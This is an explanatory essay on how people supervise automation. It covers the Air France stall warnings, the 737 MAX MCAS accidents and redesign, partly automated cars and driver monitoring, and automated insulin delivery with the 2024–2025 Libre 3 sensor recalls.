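The BEA offers several reasons why the crew may not have responded to the stall warning. An altitude alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the continuous stall warning, so the cockpit was already noisy. Two brief stall warnings at the start may have made the later one seem false. The pilot may have mistaken the shaking of the stalled wing for a sign of excessive speed. In similar incidents, other crews had also tended to treat the stall warning as spurious.

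Another display, the flight director, pointed the wrong way. It is a pair of green bars that show a pilot where to put the nose. The bars vanished when the airspeed readings failed and came back automatically when two readings agreed again, but now in a mode set to climb at 1,400 feet a minute. Just as the continuous stall warning began, they directed the pilot to raise the nose slightly. The pilot may have followed them because they were among the few things in the cockpit that seemed to make sense.

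Training is the main competing explanation, and the investigators gave it a lot of weight. The copilots had never practised manual flying at high altitude, or the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. They had experienced the stall warning in a simulator, at low altitude and when they expected it. The investigators also cited surprise and the breakdown of teamwork. The report does not choose between the crew and the design as the cause. According to the report, the aircraft's safety case relied on the assumption that any crew would first steady the flight path and then quickly find the right procedure, and this assumption failed.

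Its recommendations covered both pilot training and cockpit systems. It asked European regulators to require stall practice at high altitude and training that includes surprise. It also asked them to review how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds and whether the flight director should come back without a pilot's action. It asked the European and American regulators together to consider an angle-of-attack display.

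### The 737 MAX and a correction that did not last

The pilots of Lion Air Flight 610 had not been told that their aircraft had a system called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. They noticed the aircraft pushing its nose down and corrected it more than twenty times, but MCAS undid the correction each time.

Boeing added MCAS because the 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At a high angle of attack, the engine housings produce extra lift that makes the control column easier to pull back, but certification rules require the pull to get heavier as the plane nears a stall. MCAS restored the heavier feel by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, so that the nose tended to drop.

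It worked in these steps:

1. A flight control computer read one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. It did not compare the reading with the other sensor.
2. If the reading was too high while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees. At 0.27 degrees a second, a full burst took a little over nine seconds.
3. If a pilot pressed the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser, MCAS stopped.
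4. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS started again if the sensor still read too high, with a fresh allowance of up to 2.5 degrees.

An early version of MCAS could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees when it extended MCAS to low-speed flight. This limit reset between activations, so it did not cap the total movement.

Pulling back on the control column did not stop MCAS. On earlier 737s, pulling against nose-down trim opens a switch that stops the electric trim. Boeing bypassed this switch for MCAS because the system had to work in manoeuvres in which the pilot is pulling. The pull still moved the elevator, the hinged rear part of the tail surface. But the stabiliser is much larger, and once it has moved far enough nose-down, the elevator cannot counteract it.

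#### The repeated cycles of the Lion Air flight

Flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. According to the October 2019 final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high. As the aircraft took off, this error triggered the 737's stall warning, which shook the captain's control column for most of the flight. The crew also saw that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

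MCAS began to act when the crew retracted the flaps. It pushed the nose down, the captain trimmed it back up with the switches, and about five seconds after he released them, MCAS pushed the nose down again. This stopped when the crew extended the flaps and resumed when they retracted them. For about six minutes, the captain kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet by trimming against each push.

The arithmetic is simple. If each burst moves the stabiliser nose-down by $m$ degrees and the pilot restores $r$ degrees, the aircraft is out of trim after $n$ cycles by

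$$S = n\,(m - r).$$

A pilot who fully reverses each nose-down movement of the stabiliser can keep doing so indefinitely. But suppose, with invented numbers, that the automation moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees nose-down each time and the pilot reverses only 1.5 degrees. After three cycles the stabiliser is 3 degrees too far nose-down, and with each cycle the pilot has to pull harder on the column to hold the aircraft level.

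Near the end of the flight, the captain handed control to the first officer without explaining how much he had been trimming. The first officer made shorter trim corrections, and the stabiliser moved further down until pulling the column was no longer enough to keep the nose up. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing everyone on board.

The pilots could see and hear that something was moving the trim, because two large wheels beside their knees turn with the stabiliser. However, another automatic system also turns these wheels in ordinary flight, so movement alone did not indicate a fault. The checklist for a runaway stabiliser described continuous movement, but MCAS paused whenever the pilots trimmed. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual with the agreement of the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack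 sensors did not work on this aircraft, because a software error had tied it to an optional display that Lion Air had not bought.

#### The cutoff switches and the manual wheel

Two switches between the pilots cut off the electric trim, and with it MCAS. The crew who flew the same aircraft the evening before, with the same faulty sensor and a third pilot in the cockpit, used the switches, trimmed by hand and landed safely in Jakarta. They reported the disagreeing instruments in the maintenance log but not the shaking column or their use of the switches, so the next crew did not learn what had worked.

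After the Lion Air accident, Boeing and the FAA told airlines to use the switches that cut off the electric trim. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 did so on 10 March 2019, but the aircraft still crashed about six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. The Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report gives the stabiliser's position on a scale where a lower number means more nose-down. The first burst of automatic trim moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1. The pilots briefly trimmed it back to 2.4, but the next burst moved it to 0.4. They trimmed it back to 2.3 and then cut off the electric trim.

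The cutoff also disabled the trim switches on the pilots' control wheels. They now had to move the stabiliser back by hand, using trim wheels that drive it through cables and a screw. The engines were still at takeoff thrust, and the aircraft had passed its maximum operating speed of 340 knots. Air loads grow roughly with the square of speed, so at 340 knots they are nearly twice those at 250. With the pilots also pulling on the elevator, these loads pressed hard on the screw. The first officer tried the wheel and said it was not working.

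More than two and a half minutes after the cutoff, the recorder shows two short nose-up inputs from the pilots' electric trim, which means that someone had switched the trim back on. The inputs moved the stabiliser only from 2.1 to 2.3 units. Five seconds later, MCAS moved it to 1.0, and the aircraft went into its final dive.

The pilots could stop the machine with the cutoff, but this also removed their quickest way to undo what it had done. A crew that trimmed fully nose-up before using the cutoff would have needed little help from the hand wheel, and a crew that reduced thrust would have found the wheel easier to turn.

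#### Pilots, maintenance and design

The KNKT named nine contributing factors and did not rank the design above the rest. A repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated the sensor, and the investigators could not establish that engineers in Bali had tested it properly when they installed it. The factors also included the incomplete log entry and the crew's handling of the aircraft and its checklists. Both pilots had shown similar weaknesses in training.

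On design, the report cited reliance on one sensor, information missing from the manuals, and Boeing's assumptions about pilots. Boeing had expected a crew to recognise unwanted trim within seconds and deal with it. This assumption followed industry guidance but was wrong. American investigators partly explained why in September 2019, when they reported that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the unwanted stabiliser movement without the shaking column and other alerts that a failed sensor would set off at the same time.

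Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS in their final report in December 2022. American and French investigators agreed that MCAS was central but objected that the report included too little about the crew, who had left the thrust high. The Ethiopians attributed the sensor's failure to electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production, while the Americans thought something had struck it, most likely a bird.

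Three crews faced the fault. One Lion Air crew landed safely, which shows that the fault was survivable and supports those who stress pilot skill. The other two crashed, one of them after the warning to airlines had gone out. A sensor that can fail on any flight needs a better safeguard than relying on the crew to find the right switch and use it at the right time, amid several false alarms. Better maintenance would have prevented the Lion Air accident, but not the Ethiopian one if the Americans are right that a bird hit the sensor.

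#### The redesigned MCAS

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019. The FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS in three main ways:

- The software compares both angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time with the flaps up, it disables MCAS for the rest of the flight.
- MCAS acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, instead of starting again after every correction.
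- MCAS can never move the stabiliser so far that the pilots cannot control the aircraft with the column alone.

The comparison would have stopped MCAS on both accident flights, because the sensors disagreed by about 21 degrees on the Lion Air aircraft and about 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one. The other two changes protect the pilots' authority if the comparison fails, for instance because both sensors are wrong in the same way. Boeing also made the sensor disagreement alert work on every aircraft, and pilots must now practise handling an MCAS failure and trimming manually in a simulator.

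Airlines have flown the redesigned aircraft since December 2020. Its software has only two sensors to compare, so it can detect a disagreement but cannot determine which reading is right. A bad sensor can therefore still set off a false stall warning that shakes one pilot's control column. A US law of December 2022 requires an additional, calculated source of angle of attack and a way for crews to silence false stall warnings. Aircraft already in service must comply within three years after the FAA certifies the largest model, the MAX 10.

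## Partly automated cars and the driver who must take over

The captain of Flight 006 disconnected the autopilot 3 minutes and 40 seconds after his engine stopped responding. In *There's an Automobile in HCI's Future*, Norman (2005) pointed out that an airline crew in trouble may have minutes to respond, while a driver might have one second. Carmakers were then selling early lane control and cruise control that maintained the distance to the car ahead. Norman warned that combining such features, as many carmakers have since done, would train drivers to be inattentive.

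### What the car does and what it leaves to the driver

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels. At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road, recognise when the system has reached its limits, and take over whenever it fails. The car may give no warning. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the driver may look away, even to watch a film, until the car requests a takeover, so the car must detect its limits early enough to give the driver time to respond.

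Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system. In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using it hit stationary vehicles at night in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes in detail how the system works.

Five radar units and a windscreen camera detect other vehicles and lane lines, and a detailed map shows the shape of the road. A second camera, on the steering column, tracks the driver's eyes and head, and a sensor measures how hard the driver turns the wheel. On mapped motorways the driver may let go of the wheel at up to 80 mph (129 km/h). Elsewhere, a hands-required mode works at up to 113 mph. An icon on the instrument panel shows which mode is on, and when the car switches from hands-free to hands-required,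 the driver gets a message to hold the wheel.

The driver can take over at any time. If the driver looks away from the road for five continuous seconds, the car shows a warning on the instrument panel, with a chime unless the driver is already looking at the panel. If the driver still does not look up, the alerts become more urgent, and then the car slows to a crawl or stops. These responses depend on the driver's behaviour or on conditions the car can recognise, so the car keeps driving when its sensors miss an obstacle.

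Ford imposed one such limit deliberately, to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges that the sensors mistake for stopped cars. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), the Mach-E's cruise control does not slow down for a stationary vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Emergency braking is a separate function and can respond at higher speeds, but Ford told the investigators that it would not expect the current generation to do so in conditions like those of the two crashes. Both cars were travelling at more than 70 mph. The owner's manual contained general warnings about cruise control but did not mention the 65 mph limit, much as Boeing's manual had left out MCAS.

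### How long a takeover takes

At 110 km/h a car covers 30.6 metres a second, or about 92 metres in three seconds. If a driver needs a time $t$ to respond and then brakes with a deceleration $a$, the stopping distance from a speed $v$ is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At about 110 kilometres per hour, a driver who takes three seconds to respond and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, travels 92 metres before the car begins to slow and another 67 metres before it stops, 159 metres in total.

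Experiments suggest that three seconds is reasonable for an average driver but far too short for some. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found a mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds, though the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. People took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when the request came as a sound or vibration, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They took longer when they were holding a device or looking at something else.

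These averages don't reveal the drivers most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang, two of the researchers who calculated them, warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that they pooled mean times, that some individuals could have taken much longer, and that they had not measured how well people drove afterwards. Times in real cars have been shorter. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, but those drivers were probably testing the cars and expecting trouble.

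The time drivers take to put their hands back on the wheel is a poor measure of when they regain control. Liang and colleagues note that this time hardly changes from one situation to another, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. They therefore measure the time to the first conscious input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

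Even the driver's first input may be a poor one. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, people given five seconds before the car reached its limit took over after 2.10 seconds on average, and people given seven seconds took 2.89. People under time pressure tend to overreact, so a quicker takeover is not necessarily better. In the studies Liang and colleagues reviewed, drivers with more time generally took over more slowly but more steadily. Experiments commonly allow seven seconds, but Gold and colleagues found that drivers given that long still had a poor grasp of the traffic around them.

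Liang and colleagues propose that a Level 3 car should predict how long its driver will need to take over and add a buffer. They calculate an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds, using the time allowances that earlier experiments recommended. At 110 km/h, the car would have to recognise the problem 264 metres ahead, and drivers could need even longer. In eight of the eleven experiments the paper lists, the recommended allowance was at least as long as the longest one tested, so those experiments could not show when extra time stops helping. It does seem to stop helping at some point, because drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm.

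Nearly all of this evidence concerns drivers who receive a request to take over. The driver of a Level 2 car that has missed an obstacle must first notice the obstacle, then realise that the car will not brake.

### Why drivers stop watching

Because a good Level 2 system rarely fails, its driver has long stretches with nothing to do. Norman (2014) argues in *The Human Side of Automation* that people's minds wander more as automation becomes more reliable and leaves them less to do. Studies on real roads, cited by the NTSB, support him. They found that drivers use their phones and other devices more with Level 2 switched on than when driving manually, and look away from the road for longer at a time.

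Watching the road may not be enough either. In 2018, Victor and colleagues reported test-track experiments in which 76 people supervised a car that drove itself very reliably for about half an hour, then failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag in its path. Reminders had kept people's eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits to some drivers. Even so, 21 of the 76 crashed into the object while looking at it.

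The drivers in those collisions saw the object, so poor vigilance cannot explain them. They apparently expected the car to deal with it, and half an hour of faultless driving had given them good reason to. In the terms used for prosthetic hands, they had learned an internal model of the car that was accurate until the car had to deal with the object. The NTSB makes a similar point about drivers who have used Level 2 for months. They stop paying attention where they have learned that it copes, such as on a straight road with little traffic, and the San Antonio crash happened on a straight road.

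Drivers can also be wrong about which mode is on or what it does. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, studied what owners expected to happen when they steered within the lane. Lane centring stayed on in the Ford and Nissan systems of the time, but not in the Tesla and General Motors systems. Most drivers believed that their own system stayed on, whether or not it did, according to *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, a summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers. A driver who wrongly believes this might steer around a pothole and then relax, assuming that the car is steering again when it isn't.

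The systems' names and advertising may add to the confusion. In another IIHS survey, between 12% and 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their Level 2 system as fully self-driving.

### Cameras that watch the driver

Older systems checked only whether the driver was turning the wheel slightly, which shows that a hand is on the wheel but is weak evidence of attention. A camera can measure where the driver is looking. The San Antonio car had one, and its data show how a driver can pass the camera's check without noticing what is on the road.

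In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the central screen, probably for navigation, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. Between these glances he looked at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The system classed him as attentive because any look at the road of 0.2 seconds or more reset its five-second timer. Under that rule, a driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.8 seconds and then glanced at the road for 0.2 seconds could spend 96% of a journey looking elsewhere without an alert.

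The San Antonio driver had received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after he had looked away for at least five seconds. He looked up both times, as Ford intended. But the NTSB estimates that he spent between 14 and 20 of his last 30 seconds looking away from the road. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, gives its top ratings only to cars with better monitoring, which counts ten seconds of looking away within any 30 as distraction and resets the count only after the driver has looked at the road for two seconds. Under that rule he should have had another warning. It is less clear whether it would have helped, since he had just returned to the screen after the previous one.

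The Philadelphia driver was probably looking at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel, but the camera system recorded her as looking ahead. When investigators had a man sit in the same position in another Mach-E and look at a phone there, the system recorded him as looking at the windscreen every time. She was also impaired by alcohol and driving at about 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone, so better gaze monitoring would have addressed only part of the problem.

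The NTSB still thinks the Ford camera is an improvement over steering sensors alone. It wants cameras to add up short glances away from the road and to distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road. These changes would address the weaknesses exposed by the two crashes, but they would not have prevented the test-track collisions, because the people in those were already looking at the object.

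### Feeling the machine's steering through the wheel

Another approach, haptic shared control, leaves part of the steering to the driver. A motor applies the machine's steering as a force on the wheel while the driver keeps hold of it. *Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011) starts from the principle that a person should interact continuously with the automation and retain final authority. The driver can feel through the wheel where the machine is steering, then yield or push back. The wearer of the Utah hand could not feel the machine's contribution in this way. Haptic shared control is closer to a body-powered hook, whose cable also transmits force in both directions.

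Drivers can take over without pressing a button. In one of three schemes compared in *Who's the Boss* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020), they took control by tensing their muscles and gave it back by relaxing them.

A simple version behaves like a spring. If the wheel is at angle $\theta$ and the machine's target is $\theta_m$, the motor applies a torque of

$$T = K(\theta_m - \theta).$$

*Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control* (Zwaan, 2018) treats the stiffness of the wheel as the machine's level of authority. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the machine is holding the wheel straight and the driver tries to turn it 5 degrees to avoid something the sensors missed. At a stiffness of 0.4 newton-metres per degree, the driver must overcome 2 newton-metres, which is about 11 newtons at the rim of a wheel with an 18 cm radius. At 2 newton-metres per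 degree, the force at the rim is about 56 newtons. The driver can still reach any angle, unlike the wearer of a prosthetic hand that blends human and machine control in fixed proportions, but must push five times as hard in an emergency.

Weak steering guidance is easy to overrule but does little for a driver who is reading a message, while strong guidance holds the lane well but the driver may come to depend on it. In *Should Drivers Be Operating Within an Automation-Free Bandwidth*, Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter tested this trade-off in a simulator with 32 people. Each person drove without guidance, with continuous guidance, with continuous guidance of twice the strength, and with two kinds that acted only when the car strayed from the middle of the lane. Near the end of each drive, the researchers switched the guidance off without warning.

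All the guidance systems prevented large errors. Continuous guidance kept the car closest to the centre of the lane, especially at double strength, but drivers briefly steered worse when it disappeared. Guidance that acted only near the edge of the lane did not have this after-effect. The drivers had apparently adjusted to the constant force within a single drive.

Drivers may also offset the added safety by driving faster. In *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding* (Melman, de Winter and Abbink, 2017), 24 people chose their own speed on a narrow simulated road. With continuous guidance they drove about 7 km/h faster than without it. Guidance that faded out at high speed, or acted only near the edge of the lane, did not have this effect.

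Varying the stiffness can ease the trade-off. *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020) describes a wheel that responds to the driver's forearm muscle activity, much as a myoelectric hand does. In one version, the guidance weakens when the driver grips harder, on the assumption that a tight grip means the driver wants control. Drivers steered with less effort in this version. In a later simulator experiment, *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021), 18 people made double lane changes, with and without a distraction. Adaptive guidance reduced their workload and their risk of leaving the lane, compared with manual steering and fixed-strength guidance. With fixed guidance, distracted drivers tended to loosen their grip and let the wheel lead them.

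Some of the evidence on engagement comes from people with an interest in the result. The NTSB says that shared steering keeps drivers more engaged, partly because they can feel that the car does not hold the lane perfectly. It cites Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura, who work for the steering supplier JTEKT. In an earlier paper, *Preventing Driver Misuse with Proactive ADAS*, they complained that carmakers developed the automation first and considered the driver afterwards. The IIHS, which does not sell steering systems, found that owners of cars with shared steering were 40 to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. These are self-reports, though, and cautious drivers may have chosen different cars from other drivers.

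*Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving* argues that cameras and reminders react only after a driver has disengaged, whereas shared steering keeps the driver continuously involved. This advantage depends on the driver holding the wheel, so a hands-free mode gives up this source of feedback in exchange for comfort. Both Mach-Es let the driver steer within the lane without switching BlueCruise off, but the San Antonio driver was not touching the wheel, and the Philadelphia driver seemed to be resting her forearms on it.

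Steering force would probably not have warned the drivers anyway. A car that has failed to detect an obstacle on a straight road applies the same gentle force to the wheel as it would if the road were empty. Shared steering can keep drivers practised and attentive, but they still have to see the stopped car themselves.

### What regulators require

The United States has no federal performance standard for driver monitoring and no federal guidelines for Level 2 systems. The Department of Transportation's policy on automated vehicles covers only Levels 3 to 5. In March 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) called monitoring standards an urgent need. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes the rules, to require monitoring that can detect phones in the driver's line of sight and glances away from the road that add up over time. It also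 asked the department for guidelines that include maximum speeds and designs that keep drivers engaged.

The NTSB can only make recommendations, and its earlier ones had made little progress. It had asked for monitoring standards in 2020. NHTSA told the investigators in July 2025 that it had the expertise to write them, and it presented early research results that November. But in 2025 NHTSA also dropped a planned proposal to make cars record more data about partial automation. Ford, in a statement reported by Shepardson, noted that one driver was impaired by alcohol and promised to take the recommendations "under serious consideration". A new US standard for emergency braking covers stationary vehicles at motorway speeds and at night, which may help more than any alert when a driver fails to respond.

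European rules go further. The European Union has required new models since 2024, and all new cars since July 2026, to monitor the driver's gaze and warn of distraction, whether the person or the system is driving. UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, specifically covers Level 2 driver assistance. It leaves responsibility with the driver but requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged and step up its warnings if not. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations.

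### Whether partial automation is the dangerous stage

Norman favours fully automated cars and expects them to prevent many deaths. He thinks the danger lies in the years before they arrive, when automation is good enough to make drivers inattentive but they must still take over in an emergency. He believes people cannot do what laws requiring them to take over demand. He proposes that drivers continually make high-level decisions about route, turns and speed while the machine handles precise steering and braking. This would keep them informed, but it would not preserve the manual skill that Bainbridge wanted operators to practise.

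He expected partial automation to reduce the number of crashes, but thought the remaining ones would tend to be large. Evidence that partly automated cars crash less often would therefore not refute him.

Tesla has published figures showing far more miles per crash with Autopilot than the US average, but drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile, and Teslas are newer than the average car. In 2024 the IIHS and the Highway Loss Data Institute examined crash and insurance records for Nissan and BMW vehicles and found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes. Simpler features, such as automatic emergency braking, have a much better record and do not require the driver to give up steering.

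The experiments support Norman's account of attention and expectation better than they support any claim about the total number of deaths. Two fatal crashes are too few to calculate a rate, and the national figures are not good enough either. Carmakers must report to NHTSA only the crashes involving Level 2 systems that they learn of. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum.

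## Automated insulin delivery and reliance on a single sensor

Someone whose pump has delivered too much insulin cannot take it back out, whereas a driver who spots a stationary car in time can still brake. The pump user can eat or drink sugar, but first has to know that something is wrong.

Insulin is a hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the body's cells. People with type 1 diabetes make little or none, so they must dose it themselves. If they take too little, their glucose rises, and over several hours their blood can become dangerously acidic (ketoacidosis). Too much insulin makes glucose fall too low (hypoglycaemia), which leaves the brain short of fuel and can cause confusion, seizures or loss of consciousness. An automated insulin delivery system takes over part of the dosing.

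### The loop of sensor, algorithm and pump

A sensor on the wearer's arm or abdomen uses a fine filament under the skin to measure glucose in the fluid between the cells every one to five minutes. Glucose in this fluid lags behind blood glucose. WTOP News' *What you should know about wearable glucose monitors in wake of recall* (2026) puts the sensor's lag behind a finger-prick blood test at up to 15 minutes. If glucose is falling by 0.1 millimoles per litre (mmol/L) a minute, a sensor 15 minutes behind will read 1.5 mmol/L too high. The wearer could be at 3.5, which is already low, while the display shows a healthy 5.0.

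An algorithm then decides how much insulin to give. Designers mostly use one of these methods, or a mixture:

- A PID controller (proportional-integral-derivative) looks at the gap between the reading and the target, how that gap has added up over time, and how fast it is changing.
- A model predictive controller simulates how glucose would respond to various doses over the next few hours. It picks the best plan, carries out the first step and recalculates when the next reading arrives.
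- A fuzzy-logic controller applies graded rules modelled on clinical judgement, such as giving more insulin when glucose is high and still rising.

*Tandem Mobi Now FDA Cleared*, a press release from the American pump maker Tandem Diabetes Care, describes an algorithm that predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. The pump delivers insulin through a thin tube under the skin. *The impact of technology on impaired awareness of hypoglycaemia* (Berry, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) explains that most current systems are "hybrid", meaning that they adjust the background supply of insulin automatically but the wearer still has to enter a dose for each meal.

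All these algorithms start from the same sensor reading, and a wrong reading that looks plausible will cause dosing errors in any of them. An algorithm can add insulin at any time, but it can reduce the effect only by withholding later doses. Insulin already under the skin keeps lowering glucose for hours, even if the pump is switched off.

### How a sensor error becomes an overdose

A simplified example, which leaves out the dosing limits of real systems, shows the effect of a false high reading. The wearer's true glucose is 7 mmol/L, but the sensor reads 11. The target is 6, and one unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose by 2 mmol/L. The system calculates

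$$\text{dose} = \frac{11-6}{2} = 2.5 \text{ units},$$

when the right dose was $(7-6)/2 = 0.5$ units. Glucose falls by 5 mmol/L, to 2, which is low enough to be an emergency.

More generally, let $G$ be the true glucose, $S$ the sensor reading, $T$ the target and $F$ the fall in glucose per unit of insulin. After the dose, the true glucose is

$$G - F\cdot\frac{S-T}{F} = T-(S-G).$$

The person's glucose ends up below the target by the amount of the sensor's error. If the sensor still reads 4 mmol/L too high at that point, it will show the target of 6 when the true level is 2, and no low-glucose alarm will sound.

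If the sensor instead reads 3 when the true value is 7, the system withholds insulin and glucose climbs. This problem usually develops more slowly, and a late dose of insulin can still correct it if someone notices before ketoacidosis sets in.

### When the body's own warnings fade

A person whose glucose has dropped to 2 mmol/L may feel symptoms. In people without diabetes, the pancreas cuts its insulin output as glucose falls. The body then releases glucagon and adrenaline, which both raise glucose, and the adrenaline also causes sweating, tingling and shaking. In type 1 diabetes, the insulin comes from outside the body, so the body cannot cut it, and the glucagon response to low glucose disappears early in the disease. Adrenaline is the main defence left, and a person who recognises its symptoms knows to eat.

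Repeated lows blunt this response too. Eventually the symptoms begin only after glucose has fallen below the level at which thinking starts to fail, so the person may be too confused to treat themselves. Doctors call this impaired awareness of hypoglycaemia. Berry and colleagues cite an estimate that 27% of people with type 1 diabetes have it, and say it makes severe hypoglycaemia, in which the person needs someone else's help, about six times as likely.

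Past episodes of low blood sugar, not the machine, took away the person's warning symptoms, and a sensor with an alarm can replace some of that feedback. In one trial that Berry and colleagues review, 52 people with impaired awareness had 14 severe episodes while using a continuous sensor and 34 while relying on finger-prick tests. But for someone who no longer gets symptoms, the sensor may be the only warning left.

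Automated delivery might restore the symptoms, since studies in the 1990s found that people could recover them by strictly avoiding lows for weeks or months. The newer evidence is limited. In a crossover experiment with 17 people, symptoms during a deliberately induced low were stronger after eight weeks of automated delivery than after eight weeks with an ordinary pump, but adrenaline levels were similar. A study that followed nine people for 26 weeks found no significant improvement. Another, with ten people, found a better adrenaline response by six months but stronger symptoms only by 18 months. People who had had diabetes the longest recovered the least.

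Larger studies use questionnaires, which are hard to interpret. One common test is a single question, "Do you know when hypos are commencing?" Someone whose phone sounds an alarm every time could truthfully answer "always" without having felt anything. Berry and colleagues distinguish this "technological awareness" from awareness of symptoms. Even with this measure, which can count reliance on alarms as awareness, Zammitt, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of impaired awareness of hypoglycaemia and severe hypoglycaemia*, found impaired awareness in 21% of 782 adults with type 1 diabetes, 89% of whom used a continuous sensor.

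### How much automation helps

The case for automated delivery is nonetheless strong. Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019), in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, randomly assigned 168 people aged 14 to 71, 112 to a closed-loop system and 56 to a pump and sensor without automated dosing. The main outcome, the share of time that the sensor showed glucose between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L, rose from 61% to 71% with the closed loop and stayed at 59% in the control group. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or more than two and a half hours a day.

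One limitation of the trial is that participants knew which treatment they had. Another, noted by 2 Minute Medicine, is that the control group's pumps could not suspend insulin when sensor data predicted low blood glucose, a feature some pumps already had, so the trial does not isolate the benefit of the more advanced automation.

Two trials published in 2025 extended the evidence to other groups. Tandem Diabetes Care, which made the pump in both, reports that pregnant women with type 1 diabetes spent about three hours more a day in their target range than women on standard treatment. In more than 300 people with type 2 diabetes, A1C, a measure of average glucose over recent months, fell by 0.9 percentage points with the system and 0.3 without it. Berry and colleagues also describe a pilot in the English health service in which time in range rose from 34.2% to 61.9%. This gain is large, though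 some of it may have other causes because the pilot compared the same people before and after.

Pausing insulin, the simplest automated function, may provide much of the protection against lows. In a trial with 153 people prone to hypoglycaemia, those whose pump could pause insulin before a predicted low had 3 severe episodes, compared with 18 among those with an ordinary pump and a sensor. Because this system could not increase insulin, it could not automatically correct high glucose, but a falsely high sensor reading could not make it deliver an extra dose either.

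Automated insulin delivery has not eliminated severe episodes of low blood sugar. In an American survey that Berry and colleagues cite, 16.6% of people using it reported at least one in the past year. This does not show that automation failed them, because people with the worst lows may be the most likely to get these systems.

### The FreeStyle Libre 3 sensor recalls

On 24 November 2025 Abbott announced a correction affecting about 3 million FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors in the United States. Its internal tests had found that some sensors read too low. Abbott (2025) traced the fault to one production line and estimated that about half of the sensors had already been used or had expired. The company had received reports of 736 severe events worldwide, 57 of them in the US, and seven deaths, all outside the US.

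*Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives a later count of 860 serious injuries and seven deaths, which Abbott had reported by 7 January 2026. The agency put the recall in its most serious class in February. The additional injury reports may partly reflect publicity, since people who hear about a fault are more likely to report it. The injuries and deaths are also described only as "associated" with the fault, which does not establish that a sensor caused each one.

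The FDA explained that someone who sees low readings over a long period may eat too many carbohydrates or skip insulin, and both raise glucose that was never low. An automated pump could also cut the insulin by itself while the wearer ate. In its notice, the FDA did not report how many of the injured had such a pump, so the episode documents a sensor failure, and its effect on automated dosing is an inference.

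False low readings can also cause harm without any change in glucose. Večernji list's *Milijuni senzora za mjerenje šećera povučeni nakon smrti pacijenata*, a Croatian report based on NBC News, describes a 71-year-old woman who went to the emergency department several times because her device showed dangerously low glucose. Finger-prick tests in hospital were normal each time. She has gone back to finger-prick tests and says she goes out less because she keeps thinking her glucose is falling.

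Abbott had recalled three batches of Libre 3 sensors in July 2024 for the opposite fault, falsely high readings. The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* warns that these could lead to severe hypoglycaemia, with seizures, coma or death. The recall had two reported injuries and no deaths, but it covered far fewer sensors than the 2025 recall, so these counts don't show that false highs are less dangerous. A false high makes a person or a pump add insulin that nobody can withdraw, and the resulting low can disable the person who would have to treat it.

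### Finger-prick tests and other independent checks

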